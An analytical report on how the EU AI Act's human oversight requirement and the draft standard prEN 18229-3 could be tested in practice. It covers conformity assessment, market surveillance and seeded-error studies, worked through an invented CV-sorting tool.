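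The committee also changed how it divided the standard. In February 2026, VDE's *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026) still described one standard for logging, transparency and human oversight. In March, Serbia's standards institute registered a part that combined transparency with human oversight, according to ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, shows that the committee had separated all three subjects by July. Part 1 now covers logging, Part 2 transparency and Part 3 human oversight.

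Oversight has gained a text of its own, but it still depends on the logs and explanations that the other two parts cover.

Germany took comments on Part 3 from 7 August to 7 October 2026, according to *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a page on the draft from DIN, the German standards body. CEN and CENELEC do not seem to have announced the result of the enquiry. Two weeks after the German deadline, the European Parliament's timeline still listed the standard as in development.

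At that point the committee had finished only one of the requested standards, EN 18286, on quality management systems. It covers how a provider organises its compliance work, so it is unlikely to contain a criterion for overseers' performance. The Parliament's timeline puts its publication in October 2026, but the Luxembourg data sheet already listed it as published in July.

EN 18286 gives a rough idea of how long it takes to get from enquiry to publication. CEN and CENELEC expected to launch its enquiry in late autumn 2025, so publication followed about eight to eleven months later. At the same pace, the human oversight standard would appear between April and July 2027, before Article 14 starts to apply in December but after the Commission's request expires on 28 February. The Commission has moved the expiry date once and could presumably do so again. It must also assess the standard before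 citing it in the Official Journal, which leaves providers little time to run a study with overseers and redesign a screen that performs badly.

Providers that want to start before the final standards are approved have to work from drafts. AESIA's *Human oversight guideline*, non-binding advice from Spain's AI supervisor, refers them to the old combined draft.

### What prEN 18229-3 covers

According to the contents list published by DIN, the clause on human oversight runs from page 13 to page 26 of a draft that ends on page 29. The headings show which subjects the draft covers, but not how strict it is or whether it sets any thresholds.

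According to *AI trustworthiness framework*, a page on the draft by the British standards body BSI, the draft does not focus on any one sector and is mainly for providers, the organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. It contains both requirements and guidance. This mix matters because, as the JRC explains, a document that gives only guidance and recommendations cannot create a presumption of conformity. If the draft requires providers to inform overseers about automation bias but only recommends testing for it, a provider could skip the test.

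**Risk scenarios and reaction time (5.2).** The draft starts from risk management, with headings on identifying risk scenarios, the "reaction timeframe" and the choice of measures. A provider can calculate a reaction time. Suppose a surgical robot starts to drift and would injure the patient ten seconds after the first detectable sign. If the system takes two seconds to raise an alarm and one second to stop, the surgeon has seven seconds to react. An engineer can measure the system's three seconds with instruments, but only a trial with surgeons can show how many of them react within seven seconds.

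Another heading concerns cases where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible, such as emergency braking, which Baum and Laux discuss. The next is "Overload and conflict", on which Articles 14 and 26 set no limits. If that clause makes providers state how many cases an overseer can handle, a recruiter who has only twenty seconds per CV could show that her employer ignored the provider's instructions. The last heading in this group covers the review of oversight assignments.

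**Three kinds of oversight (5.3).** The draft sorts oversight measures into retrospective review, alert-triggered intervention and continuous monitoring. They expose an overseer to very different shares of a system's errors. Take the fictitious credit tool that makes 1,000 recommendations, 50 of them wrong, and a loan officer who catches 60% of the errors she sees:

| Measure | Errors she sees | Errors she catches |
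|---|---|---|
| Review of a random tenth of past decisions | 5 | 3 |
| Alerts that flag 80% of the errors | 40 | 24 |
| Continuous monitoring of every recommendation | 50 | 30 |

With alerts, the combined hit rate is 0.8 × 0.6, or 48%. A provider that reported only the 80% would greatly overstate how well the oversight works, and one that tested only the officer would also overstate it. A useful test has to include both the alert and the person who responds to it.

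The officer's 60% detection rate would probably not stay constant either. If the alerts also flag 60 correct recommendations, 40% of the files she opens contain an error, compared with 5% under continuous monitoring. Since people tend to report more errors when errors are common, she might catch more than 24.

Retrospective review looks poor in this comparison, and it comes too late for an applicant who has already been refused a loan. But it is well suited to finding problems that can't be seen in any single file, such as unfairness towards a group.

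**Measures left to deployers (5.4).** The draft has headings on the conditions for leaving oversight measures to the deployer, on "Limitations on residual risk" and on notifications that the deployer implements. A strict limit on residual risk could stop providers from passing most of the work to deployers. A numerical limit, unlike a duty to describe the remaining risk in a document, would force the provider to estimate how many of the remaining errors the deployer's staff can catch.

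**Automation bias and human factors (5.5).** The headings on awareness and testing are both on page 21, and the next clause starts on the same page, so the two sections together take up less than a page. Biometric identification gets more than two pages. A short section could still be strict, since one sentence could require a trial with overseers and set a pass mark. The clause may also be fairly new. VDE's February summary of what the combined draft would cover did not mention automation bias, although VDE may have left it out.

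"Testing for automation bias" could mean at least three things. A provider could try out its tool with a sample of competent overseers before selling it. It could give deployers a test to use on their own staff. Or it could check the tool against a list of known causes of the bias, which is roughly the cheaper option that Laux and Ruschemeier suggest.

A trial before sale fits the standard best, since the presumption of conformity concerns the provider's duties. It would reveal an interface that misleads most people, but it could miss problems that arise only under a particular employer's quotas. A test at the deployer's premises would find those problems, but the provider may have no way to make a customer run it. The checklist involves no overseers, so a provider could tick every item and still have a tool whose wrong scores most recruiters accept.

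**Interpretation and intervention (5.6 and 5.7).** The draft covers training material for overseers, whom it calls "designated persons", and support for interpreting outputs. It then treats disregarding, overriding and reversing an output separately. With the CV-sorting tool, a recruiter disregards a score if she decides without it, overrides it if she replaces it with her own decision, and reverses it if she undoes a rejection that has already taken effect.

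Reversal is the hardest to provide. Changing "rejected" to "invited" in the database does not bring back an applicant who has accepted another job, so a realistic test would check whether a reversal comes in time to help. A further heading covers the transition to a safe state, which corresponds to the stop function in point (e) of Article 14(4). The clause has no separate heading for the overseer's power to decide not to use the system at all, which point (d) also requires, though its general part may cover this.

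**Biometric identification (5.8).** This clause has the most detailed headings, which cover the technical prevention of unreviewed outputs, the review process and its interface, mechanisms that keep the reviewers independent, documentation, and the reviewers' competence. The part on independence may settle what the Act means when it requires two people to verify a match "separately". If it requires the software to hide the first reviewer's verdict from the second, a tester could check in minutes whether the software does so.

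### Which clauses need a test with people

The table below sorts the main clauses by the evidence that could verify them. The sorting is an interpretation of the headings in light of Article 14 and does not come from JTC 21.

| Clause | Inspection of documents and screens | Technical test | Study with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.2 Risk scenarios and reaction time | Does the risk file state how much time is available? | How quickly does the system raise an alarm and stop? | Do overseers react in the time that remains? |
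| 5.3 Kinds of oversight | Has the provider justified its choice? | Do alerts flag known errors? | What share of the errors do overseers catch? |
| 5.4 Measures left to deployers | Do the instructions describe them? | Do notifications reach the right person? | Can ordinary staff carry them out? |
| 5.5 Automation bias | Has the provider explained the bias? | Little to test | Do overseers make more mistakes when the AI is wrong than when they work alone? |
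| 5.6 Interpretation | Is there suitable training material? | Does the explanation match how the system works? | Do overseers understand the output correctly? |
| 5.7 Intervention | Does the screen offer the controls? | Do they work, and does the system stop safely? | Do overseers use them when they should? |
| 5.8 Biometric identification | Are there records of the reviewers' training? | Does the system block a match until two people have confirmed it? | How many false matches do both reviewers confirm? |

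Every clause raises a question that only a study with people can answer, but a provider would not need a separate study for each of the seven. For a CV-sorting tool, a single trial in which recruiters handle a realistic mix of correct and wrong scores could answer most of these questions. The clause on intervention needs the least human testing for simple software, because a script can test every button, and the most for a surgical robot.

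A provider could also complete the columns on inspection and technical tests without meeting any overseers. Only the heading on automation bias mentions testing, and no heading mentions a metric or a pass mark for oversight as a whole, though the text below the headings may. If it does not, the standard could have a clause for almost every element of Article 14 except the requirement that people can oversee the system "effectively", and the Commission would have to decide whether that counts as the full coverage it requested.

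### The risk management standard and the pass mark

prEN 18228, the draft standard on risk management that prEN 18229-3 has to fit with, does not set a pass mark. CEN and CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) requires providers to set objective criteria for which risks are acceptable, but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". The provider of the CV-sorting tool would therefore choose its own limit on acceptable risk, and that limit would determine the hit rate recruiters need to achieve.

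The draft has clauses on test plans, testing in real-world conditions, verifying risk controls and evaluating the remaining risk. VDE also describes human oversight as a risk control that the provider must implement and verify. Both support the argument that a provider has to test any oversight it relies on to reduce risk.

The definitions weaken the argument. "Verification" means confirming through objective evidence that specified requirements have been fulfilled, and the evidence may come from inspections, tests, calculations or a review of documents. What the provider has to do therefore depends on how it words the requirement. A screenshot is enough to show that the screen has an override button, but not that recruiters catch four errors in five. A provider that wants to avoid a trial has an obvious reason to choose the first kind of requirement.

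The CEN and CENELEC draft defines the object of a test as a "work product", such as a software component or a user guide. A recruiter is not a work product, and the recruiter and tool together fit the definition awkwardly. However, according to a note on real-world testing, such testing can include a usability study and can require human participants. The definitions therefore allow studies with people but don't require them.

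The definition of foreseeable misuse could also help those who want such studies. It covers use outside the intended purpose that results from predictable human behaviour, even if unintentional. If the instructions tell recruiters to read each CV before they confirm a rejection, confirming without reading could count as foreseeable misuse. The provider would then have to include it in its risk analysis and estimate how often it happens. The provider could hardly estimate this for a new interface without watching people use it.

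The risk management draft also contains an outdated reference. It incorporates requirements from prEN 18229-1 under the old title "Logging, transparency and human oversight", but Part 1 now covers only logging, so a provider who follows the reference literally will look for the human oversight requirements in the wrong document. The Commission's request requires clear and specific references. The mistake is easy to correct, but under the faster procedure the correction could have to wait for the next version if it arrives as an enquiry comment.

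International standards bodies are preparing a separate document, ISO/IEC 42105, with guidance on human oversight of AI systems. The comment period on the draft ended on 16 February 2026, according to DIN's *Information technology* (2025), and the Luxembourg data sheet still listed the document as under development in July. Because it only offers guidance, it could not give providers a presumption of conformity. The Commission also allows European standards to build on international ones only where the international standards are compatible with the Act's purpose.

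They may not be, according to the JRC, because existing international work on AI tends to protect the objectives of the organisation that uses the system, while the Act protects the people the system affects. A bank that wrongly refuses one small loan loses a little interest, but the applicant may lose a home. An oversight test that weighted errors by their cost to the bank could pass an officer who misses most of the wrongful refusals. ISO/IEC 42105 could still be useful for practical advice, since the JRC expects a few core standards to set requirements and refer to other documents for detail.

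### Who writes the standard

If the final standard does not require tests with people, outsiders will find it hard to learn who argued against such tests. JTC 21 shares its minutes and participant lists only with participants. The Commission gave data protection and copyright as the reasons, according to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions.

In July 2025, the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman that a few large companies dominated the work. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, the minutes and the working documents, and to make consultants disclose their clients. It argued that the Court of Justice treats harmonised standards as part of EU law, so the process that creates them should be as open as other lawmaking. CEN and CENELEC say that JTC 21 has attracted the widest participation ever in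 European AI standardisation, including small companies, academics and civil society groups.

The experts' affiliations matter because testing human oversight with people costs money, and the companies that would pay for the tests have an interest in a clause that costs less to comply with. A reader who knew that most supporters of a checklist worked for providers would want to look at their reasons more closely. The companies' experts could still be right, and they may know better than anyone which tests are practicable.

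In its reply, the European Commission said it held no documents showing the experts' affiliations and did not receive the minutes directly. Seven of its officials follow JTC 21 as observers. In February 2025, about a dozen officials reviewed all existing drafts, and the Commission intends to assess the final standards with its own experts. It can refuse to cite a standard that does not guarantee the protection the Act requires. Parliament and the member states can object after citation, and the Commission can then keep, restrict or withdraw the reference.

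The Commission also said that it may not interfere with the technical content of a standard that meets the legal requirements. For human oversight, the technical content is hard to separate from the legal requirements. The number of errors a test should contain looks like a technical question, but before citing the standard the Commission would have to answer the legal question of whether oversight can count as effective if nobody has tested it with people.

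The European Ombudsman was dissatisfied with the reply and in April 2026 asked for a meeting to discuss whether the Commission has legal means to demand more openness from the standards bodies. According to the Ombudsman's case record, the inquiry ended on 25 November with a finding of no maladministration. Two days later, the Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reported that the Ombudsman had nevertheless asked the Commission to make the process more transparent.

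The finished text should be easier to obtain than the minutes. In March 2024, the Court of Justice recognised an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards, and the Commission accepts in its 2025 request that people may ask for access to the AI standards on that basis. During the enquiry, anyone in a country with a CEN or CENELEC member could comment on the draft. Germany's standards body charged at least €105.20 for a copy. The British body had a web page where people could read the draft and comment on it, and the page showed four comments.

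## Who would check compliance, and by what test?

If the final standard leaves tests with people optional, much will depend on who examines a provider's evidence and what they can demand. For the CV-sorting tool, nobody outside the provider has to examine the evidence before the tool goes on sale. A public authority can examine it later, usually after someone has given it a reason to.

### Before the sale

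The European Commission's *Article 43* specifies who carries out the conformity assessment. It assigns some of the work to notified bodies, which are outside assessors that a national authority has designated.

| System | Who assesses it before sale |
|---|---|
| Annex III uses other than biometrics, such as CV sorting or credit scoring | The provider |
| Biometric systems whose provider has fully applied harmonised standards | The provider or a notified body, as the provider prefers |
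| Other biometric systems | A notified body |
| Products under Section A of Annex I | Whoever product law requires, which may be a notified body |

If a biometric system meant for police, immigration or asylum authorities needs a notified body, the market surveillance authority acts as that body. The Omnibus amended Article 43, but its recitals still describe biometrics as the only Annex III area in which notified bodies have a role.

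Providers of biometric systems can choose self-assessment only if harmonised standards exist or the Commission has issued common specifications as a substitute. The delay to the standards could therefore send more biometric systems to outside assessors, at least for a time.

Self-assessment follows a procedure called internal control. The provider checks its own quality management system, compares its technical documentation with the Act's requirements, and confirms that its development process and its monitoring after sale match that documentation.

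Under Annex VII, a notified body can demand further evidence or tests, and can carry out its own tests if it is not satisfied with the provider's. Article 43 extends these powers to AI in regulated products. An assessor of a surgical robot could therefore reject a report on the stop function because no surgeon took part in the trials, but the provider of the CV-sorting tool has no outside assessor.

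The Commission may extend outside assessment to the other Annex III areas. Before doing so, it must consider how well internal control prevents harm and whether there are enough notified bodies. For human oversight, the Commission would need to know how many errors overseers catch, which providers may not have measured.

### What goes into the provider's file

The technical documentation is the main evidence in a self-assessment and probably the first thing an authority would request in an investigation. The European Commission's text of Annex IV mentions oversight twice. The provider must assess which measures Article 14 requires, including technical measures that help deployers interpret the output. The provider must also describe those measures in its account of how people monitor and control the system.

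Other parts of the file can contain evidence about oversight. The provider must include signed test reports, its plan for evaluating the system after sale, and an explanation of why its performance metrics suit the system.

Annex IV does not require providers to report what share of errors an overseer catches. The "assessment" of oversight measures could be a page of reasoning by someone who has never watched a recruiter use the tool. The file might contain even less detail if the provider follows a harmonised standard, because it then only has to list the standard instead of describing its solutions in detail, as a provider that uses no such standard must.

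### What the deployer records

High-risk systems must log events that help identify risks, support the provider's monitoring after sale and let the deployer monitor the system. For remote biometric identification, the Act lists what the logs must at least include, such as the identity of the people who verified a match. It gives no such list for a CV-sorting tool, so that tool's log could include every score but not what the recruiter did with it.

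In its December 2025 guideline, the Spanish supervisor AESIA advises recording both the action the system proposed and the action the responsible person finally took. A deployer needs both to calculate an override rate.

Article 27 of the Act also requires some deployers to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use a system. This applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and deployers that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. The assessment must describe how the deployer will implement the oversight measures in the system's instructions, and the deployer must report the results to the market surveillance authority.

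A city council that hires staff with the CV-sorting tool would have to do this, but the retail chain would not. The council would write its description before the oversight began. It must update the description if circumstances change, but Article 27 does not require it to report how well the recruiters perform.

### After the sale

Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime, so that the provider can evaluate whether the system still meets the Act's design requirements, including human oversight under Article 14. A monitoring plan that tracks only accuracy therefore leaves out part of what the provider has to evaluate.

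The Act originally called for a binding template for these monitoring plans. In the Omnibus, the European Union replaced it with guidance and a voluntary template, which the Commission must publish by 2 September 2027, three months before Article 14 applies to Annex III systems. The template could include a line for the overseers' hit rate and false override rate. Providers would not have to measure these rates, but one that left the line blank could expect to be asked why.

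Market surveillance authorities are the national bodies that check products already on sale. For AI that banks use in their financial services, the authority is normally the financial supervisor. The authorities can demand the provider's documentation and data sets, and they evaluate a system if they have sufficient reason to think it presents a risk. If the system breaches the Act, they can order the provider to correct, withdraw or recall it.

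Market surveillance authorities can also require measures against a system that complies with the Act but still endangers health, safety or fundamental rights. This could matter if the capability reading of Article 14 prevails. A provider might convince the authority that an override button and good instructions satisfy Article 14, and still have to act because the tool keeps excluding suitable applicants from a minority group.

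However, someone has to notice the problem first. Each applicant sees only one rejection, so a tool that wrongly rejects hundreds of people may never lead to a reported incident. Equality bodies and other authorities that protect fundamental rights can help detect such problems. Under the Omnibus, they can request documentation through the market surveillance authority, which should respond without undue delay. If the documents are not enough, they can ask that authority to organise a technical test of the system. Such a test could show that the tool scores women lower, but not whether recruiters correct those scores.

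A provider that breaches Article 14, or a deployer that breaches Article 26, risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Giving authorities incorrect or misleading information can lead to a fine of up to €7.5 million or 1% of turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two amounts.

A retail chain with a turnover of €2 billion could be fined up to €60 million for breaching Article 26, while a software company with a turnover of €4 million could be fined up to €120,000 for breaching Article 14. A small provider might therefore decide that a study of its overseers is not worth the money, although an order to withdraw its only product would hurt it far more than the fine.

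### Checklists and experiments

In their 2025 paper on compliance testing, Langer and colleagues compare two ways to check oversight. An auditor with a checklist might confirm that the overseer has heard about automation bias, has had adequate training and has a stop button. A checklist is quick and can be reused across many systems, but an overseer could meet every item and still catch few errors.

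A complete checklist would also be hard to write, because it could cover the overseer's skills, the maximum shift length and many other details, at any level of precision. Langer and colleagues add that it is unclear how often an auditor should repeat the check, or whether signs of a breach should trigger a new check.

The alternative is to have overseers monitor the system for a set time and count how many bad outputs they detect and correctly override. Such experiments can also compare several kinds of explanation or interface to find which helps most. They provide direct evidence of effectiveness, but they require money and people who know how to run them. Results from one use of AI may not apply to another, because monitoring an autonomous vehicle requires hours of attention, while reviewing job applications may require training in ethical reasoning.

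Langer and colleagues suggest combining checklists with experiments, for instance by adding an experiment when a checklist gives unclear results. But a checklist can give clear results even when oversight is ineffective. The CV-sorting tool has a button, a training course and a warning about automation bias, so its checklist would not prompt an experiment. It would be better to base the decision on how much the provider relies on the overseer. If the provider claims in its risk file that recruiters remove most of the tool's errors, it should test that claim, even if the checklist results are clear.

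Two recent attempts to turn the Act into practical checks show how easily oversight ends up being checked by checklist rather than tested. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2025) sorts the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into eleven groups and matches each group with methods for verifying it. It labels each method a control (a procedure, document or organisational safeguard) or a test (an empirical evaluation of the system).

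All seven of their methods for human oversight are controls, whereas five of their seven methods for technical robustness are tests. The oversight controls include confirming an operator can take over at any time, checking the company has defined its oversight arrangements, and ensuring it keeps tamper-evident logs. Three of the oversight controls concern users' consent and preferences, which Article 14 does not mention, and none concerns automation bias.

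One of the oversight methods is to assess whether operators "are able to supervise the AI system and intervene when necessary". The mapping classes this as a control, although it sounds like a question for an experiment. Buscemi and colleagues do not present their list as exhaustive, and they drew it largely from existing standards and audit manuals, so it probably reflects what auditors already know how to check.

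*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) contains a more detailed list for systems like the CV-sorting tool, with 94 requirements and 488 questions, 40 of them on Article 14. The researchers developed the list with software and compliance staff at the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo.

Most of those 40 questions are about what the provider has designed or supplied. The questions on automation bias, for example, cover which design choices reduce it, what information the recruiter sees and whether more than one person reviews each case. A provider could answer them all without knowing how often recruiters are wrong.

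The questions on Annex IV are more demanding. They cover which "tests/drills/usability studies" demonstrate that overseers can detect anomalies and override or stop the system, and what evidence shows that the measures against over-reliance work. Annex IV requires only an assessment of the measures needed, so Punzi and colleagues go further than its wording. Their list does not specify what result would be good enough, and they have not yet evaluated the list in studies with users.

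### One CV-sorting tool, checked three ways

The CV-sorting tool in the earlier example wrongly rejects 5 of every 100 suitable applicants. Its provider accepts a final error rate of only 1 in 100, because it assumes that recruiters will catch the other four errors. These figures are invented.

An inspector spends two days checking the documents and the software. The override and stop functions work, the instructions explain automation bias, and the retail chain's recruiters have training certificates. She also finds that the tool emails rejected applicants within a minute of the recruiter's confirmation, which leaves almost no time to reverse a mistake. This is a serious fault, but the provider can fix it in an afternoon.

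But she cannot know whether recruiters rescue four in five. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, whose author runs a compliance firm, argues more generally that a regulator can observe that someone assigned and trained an overseer, but cannot verify the overseer's ability to override. That is true if the regulator only inspects documents, but a test with known errors can make the ability at least partly visible.

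The provider then runs a seeded-error study. It recruits 40 people who hire staff for retail companies and asks each to review 150 rejections, at about a minute per rejection. In 15 of the 150, the tool has wrongly rejected an applicant who meets every requirement in the job advertisement.

| | Rejections reviewed | Overridden | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool wrong | 600 | 270 | 45% |
| Tool correct | 5,400 | 324 | 6% |

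If recruiters' true hit rates typically vary by 15 points around the average, the margin of error is about six points either way. The assumed 80% is therefore far too high. With a hit rate of 45%, the share of suitable applicants who still lose out is

5% × (1 − 0.45) = 2.75%

or almost three times what the provider called acceptable.

The provider changes the screen so that the score appears only after the recruiter has read the CV. A second study with 40 new recruiters gives a hit rate of 63%, with no increase in false overrides. The share of suitable applicants who lose out falls to 1.85%. To reach 1%, the provider would also have to reduce the tool's errors from 5 to about 2.7 in 100 without making the remaining errors harder to spot.

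The study disproves an assumption and helps the provider improve the screen. But its participants know they are being watched, and one in ten of the rejections they see is wrong, which may be more than they would see at work. The provider also chose only errors that nobody could dispute, so the study cannot show how recruiters treat an applicant with an unusual career on whom experts would disagree. Nor can it show whether recruiters would notice that the tool disadvantages older people.

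The retail chain now buys the tool with the new screen and monitors its use. In one month, the tool recommends 20,000 rejections and recruiters override 400 of them, or 2%. On its own, this rate could mean that the tool makes few mistakes with the chain's applicants, or that the recruiters hardly check its recommendations.

The chain therefore asks experienced recruiters to review a random sample of both kinds of decision, without showing them the score or their colleagues' verdicts. They agree with 70 of 100 overrides, which suggests that about 280 of the 400 were right. Among 200 confirmed rejections they find 8 suitable applicants, or 4%, which suggests that recruiters missed about 784 people among the 19,600 rejections they confirmed. The estimated hit rate is

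280 / (280 + 784) ≈ 26%

The second sample contains only 8 missed applicants, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 16% to 41%. Even 41% is far below the 63% in the provider's second study.

A likely explanation is that the chain's recruiters spend less time on each CV, a median of 20 seconds in the log compared with about a minute in the study. The chain could check this by giving some recruiters a minute per CV for a month and repeating the review. If their hit rate rises towards 63% while their colleagues' stays the same, the workload is the problem.

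Monitoring has limits too. The experienced recruiters may overlook the same people their colleagues did, which would make the hit rate look better than it is. The chain also discovers mistakes only after applicants have received their rejections, although it can still invite the eight it found.

The chain may want to know whether recruiters overrule the system in favour of applicants from ethnic minorities as often as they do for others. EU data protection law generally restricts the use of data on ethnicity, but the Omnibus allows deployers of high-risk systems to process it in exceptional cases where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The chain would have to restrict access to the data, delete it afterwards, and show that other data, including anonymised data, would not be enough.

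### Staff and workloads the provider never sees

In the example, the provider measured 63% and the chain 26% with the same software. No study before sale can cover every customer's recruiters and quotas, so a provider could fairly say its result shows only what is possible under good conditions.

The provider can at least state those conditions. Punzi and colleagues ask which workload limits are needed to guarantee that people can intervene in time. If the provider's instructions state that the 63% figure applies to trained recruiters who spend a minute on each CV, a chain that allows only 20 seconds can't rely on it. If the one-minute review is also part of the oversight measures, the chain may be breaching its duty to follow the instructions.

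A provider could abuse this by specifying working conditions that hardly any employer offers. But Article 14 covers reasonably foreseeable misuse, so a provider that knows its customers rush should also test recruiters at 20 seconds and publish both results.

AESIA proposes a way for deployers to test their own staff. The provider builds a "forced error" mode that deliberately produces some wrong outputs, and the deployer uses this mode before introducing the system and as part of training. In AESIA's example, an automated insulin pump proposes an unsuitable dose based on abnormal blood values, and the doctor has to recognise the mistake and enter the right dose.

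This removes much of the work for the deployer, which would otherwise have to invent the errors. AESIA restricts the mode to test environments because a deliberate error in live use could lead to a real one. The drawback is that staff know they are being tested. The chain would get the most from combining the forced errors, where the right answer is known for certain, with a review of its live decisions, which shows how staff work on ordinary days.

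### Results that go out of date

If a third of the chain's recruiters leave every year, only 44% of those it tested will still be there after two years. The software may change faster. Punzi and colleagues point out that many recruitment tools rely on a language model from another company, which may update it outside the provider's control. The tool could then suddenly start making different mistakes, while the recruiters keep looking for the old ones.

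Article 43 requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification. If a system continues to learn after sale, changes that the provider planned and documented in advance do not count as substantial. New recruiters or a higher quota would not trigger a new assessment either, because they do not change the system.

Punzi and colleagues want providers to explain how they reassess oversight whenever the model, the data or the interface changes. Repeating the full study each time would be excessive, so after a minor update the provider could run a short one with ten recruiters and 15 errors each. This would measure the hit rate to within about 12 percentage points, which is enough to detect a fall from 63% to 40% but not to 58%. A deployer could test new recruiters during their training and review a sample of live decisions every quarter.

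The provider also needs to know when the underlying model changes. It can arrange for the model's supplier to give advance notice and keep the old version available long enough to run the short study. A small provider may lack the bargaining power to get these terms. If so, it should at least record which version each test used.

### What small firms can afford

Each of the provider's two studies takes 100 hours of recruiters' time, not counting the work of designing the test, preparing the CVs and analysing the results. A large software company can do this easily, but a firm with ten employees may have nobody who knows how. Langer and colleagues fear that uncertainty about what counts as compliance could also discourage small businesses from using AI systems.

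According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Omnibus simplifies documentation duties for small and medium-sized companies and for somewhat larger ones it calls small mid-caps. This reduces paperwork but not the cost of recruiters' time.

Sharing the work would help more. Langer and colleagues suggest that oversight requirements may need to draw on meta-analyses. If these showed that hiding the score until the recruiter has read the CV reliably improves detection, a small provider could adopt that design and check it with a short study. An industry association or public body could also maintain a common set of CVs with known errors, but it would have to replace them regularly to keep providers from training recruiters to recognise the test.

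A small deployer can start with much less. A shop with two recruiters cannot measure a hit rate precisely, but if each of them misses 18 of 20 forced errors, the owner knows enough to stop relying on their approval.

### Who sets the pass mark

Someone has to decide whether 63% is enough. Punzi and colleagues ask the provider how it chose its acceptance threshold for each metric, which leaves the choice to the company that wants to sell the tool. Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards almost any arrangement could count as compliant, and that a company can always claim in hindsight that its choice was the best possible one.

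Setting the threshold before the test would prevent the worst of this. A provider that had committed to 80% could not say after the first study that 45% was adequate, but it could have chosen a more lenient threshold from the start.

Comparing these results with hiring before the tool would give an outside reference point. Suppose the chain's recruiters overlooked 4 of every 100 suitable applicants when they read every CV themselves. Under the conditions of the provider's second study, only 1.85 in 100 lose out, which is a clear improvement. At the chain's actual hit rate of 26%, 3.7 in 100 lose out, which is hardly better than before. By this measure, the tool is worth using only if recruiters have enough time.

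The comparison also has limits. A tool slightly better than a very poor hiring process would pass, and the test can't be applied to a new use with no earlier human practice to compare. Langer and colleagues also expect the necessary level of oversight to depend on the risk, and think public bodies may face stricter requirements than private companies. A single European hit rate for every high-risk system would therefore make little sense.

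Sector standards could set minimum levels where there is enough evidence. Until then, the most workable arrangement is for the provider to propose a threshold and justify it in the technical documentation before testing, and for the notified body or market surveillance authority to reject it if the remaining risk is too high. The CV-sorting tool has no notified body, so the market surveillance authority would make that decision only after the tool had started rejecting applicants.
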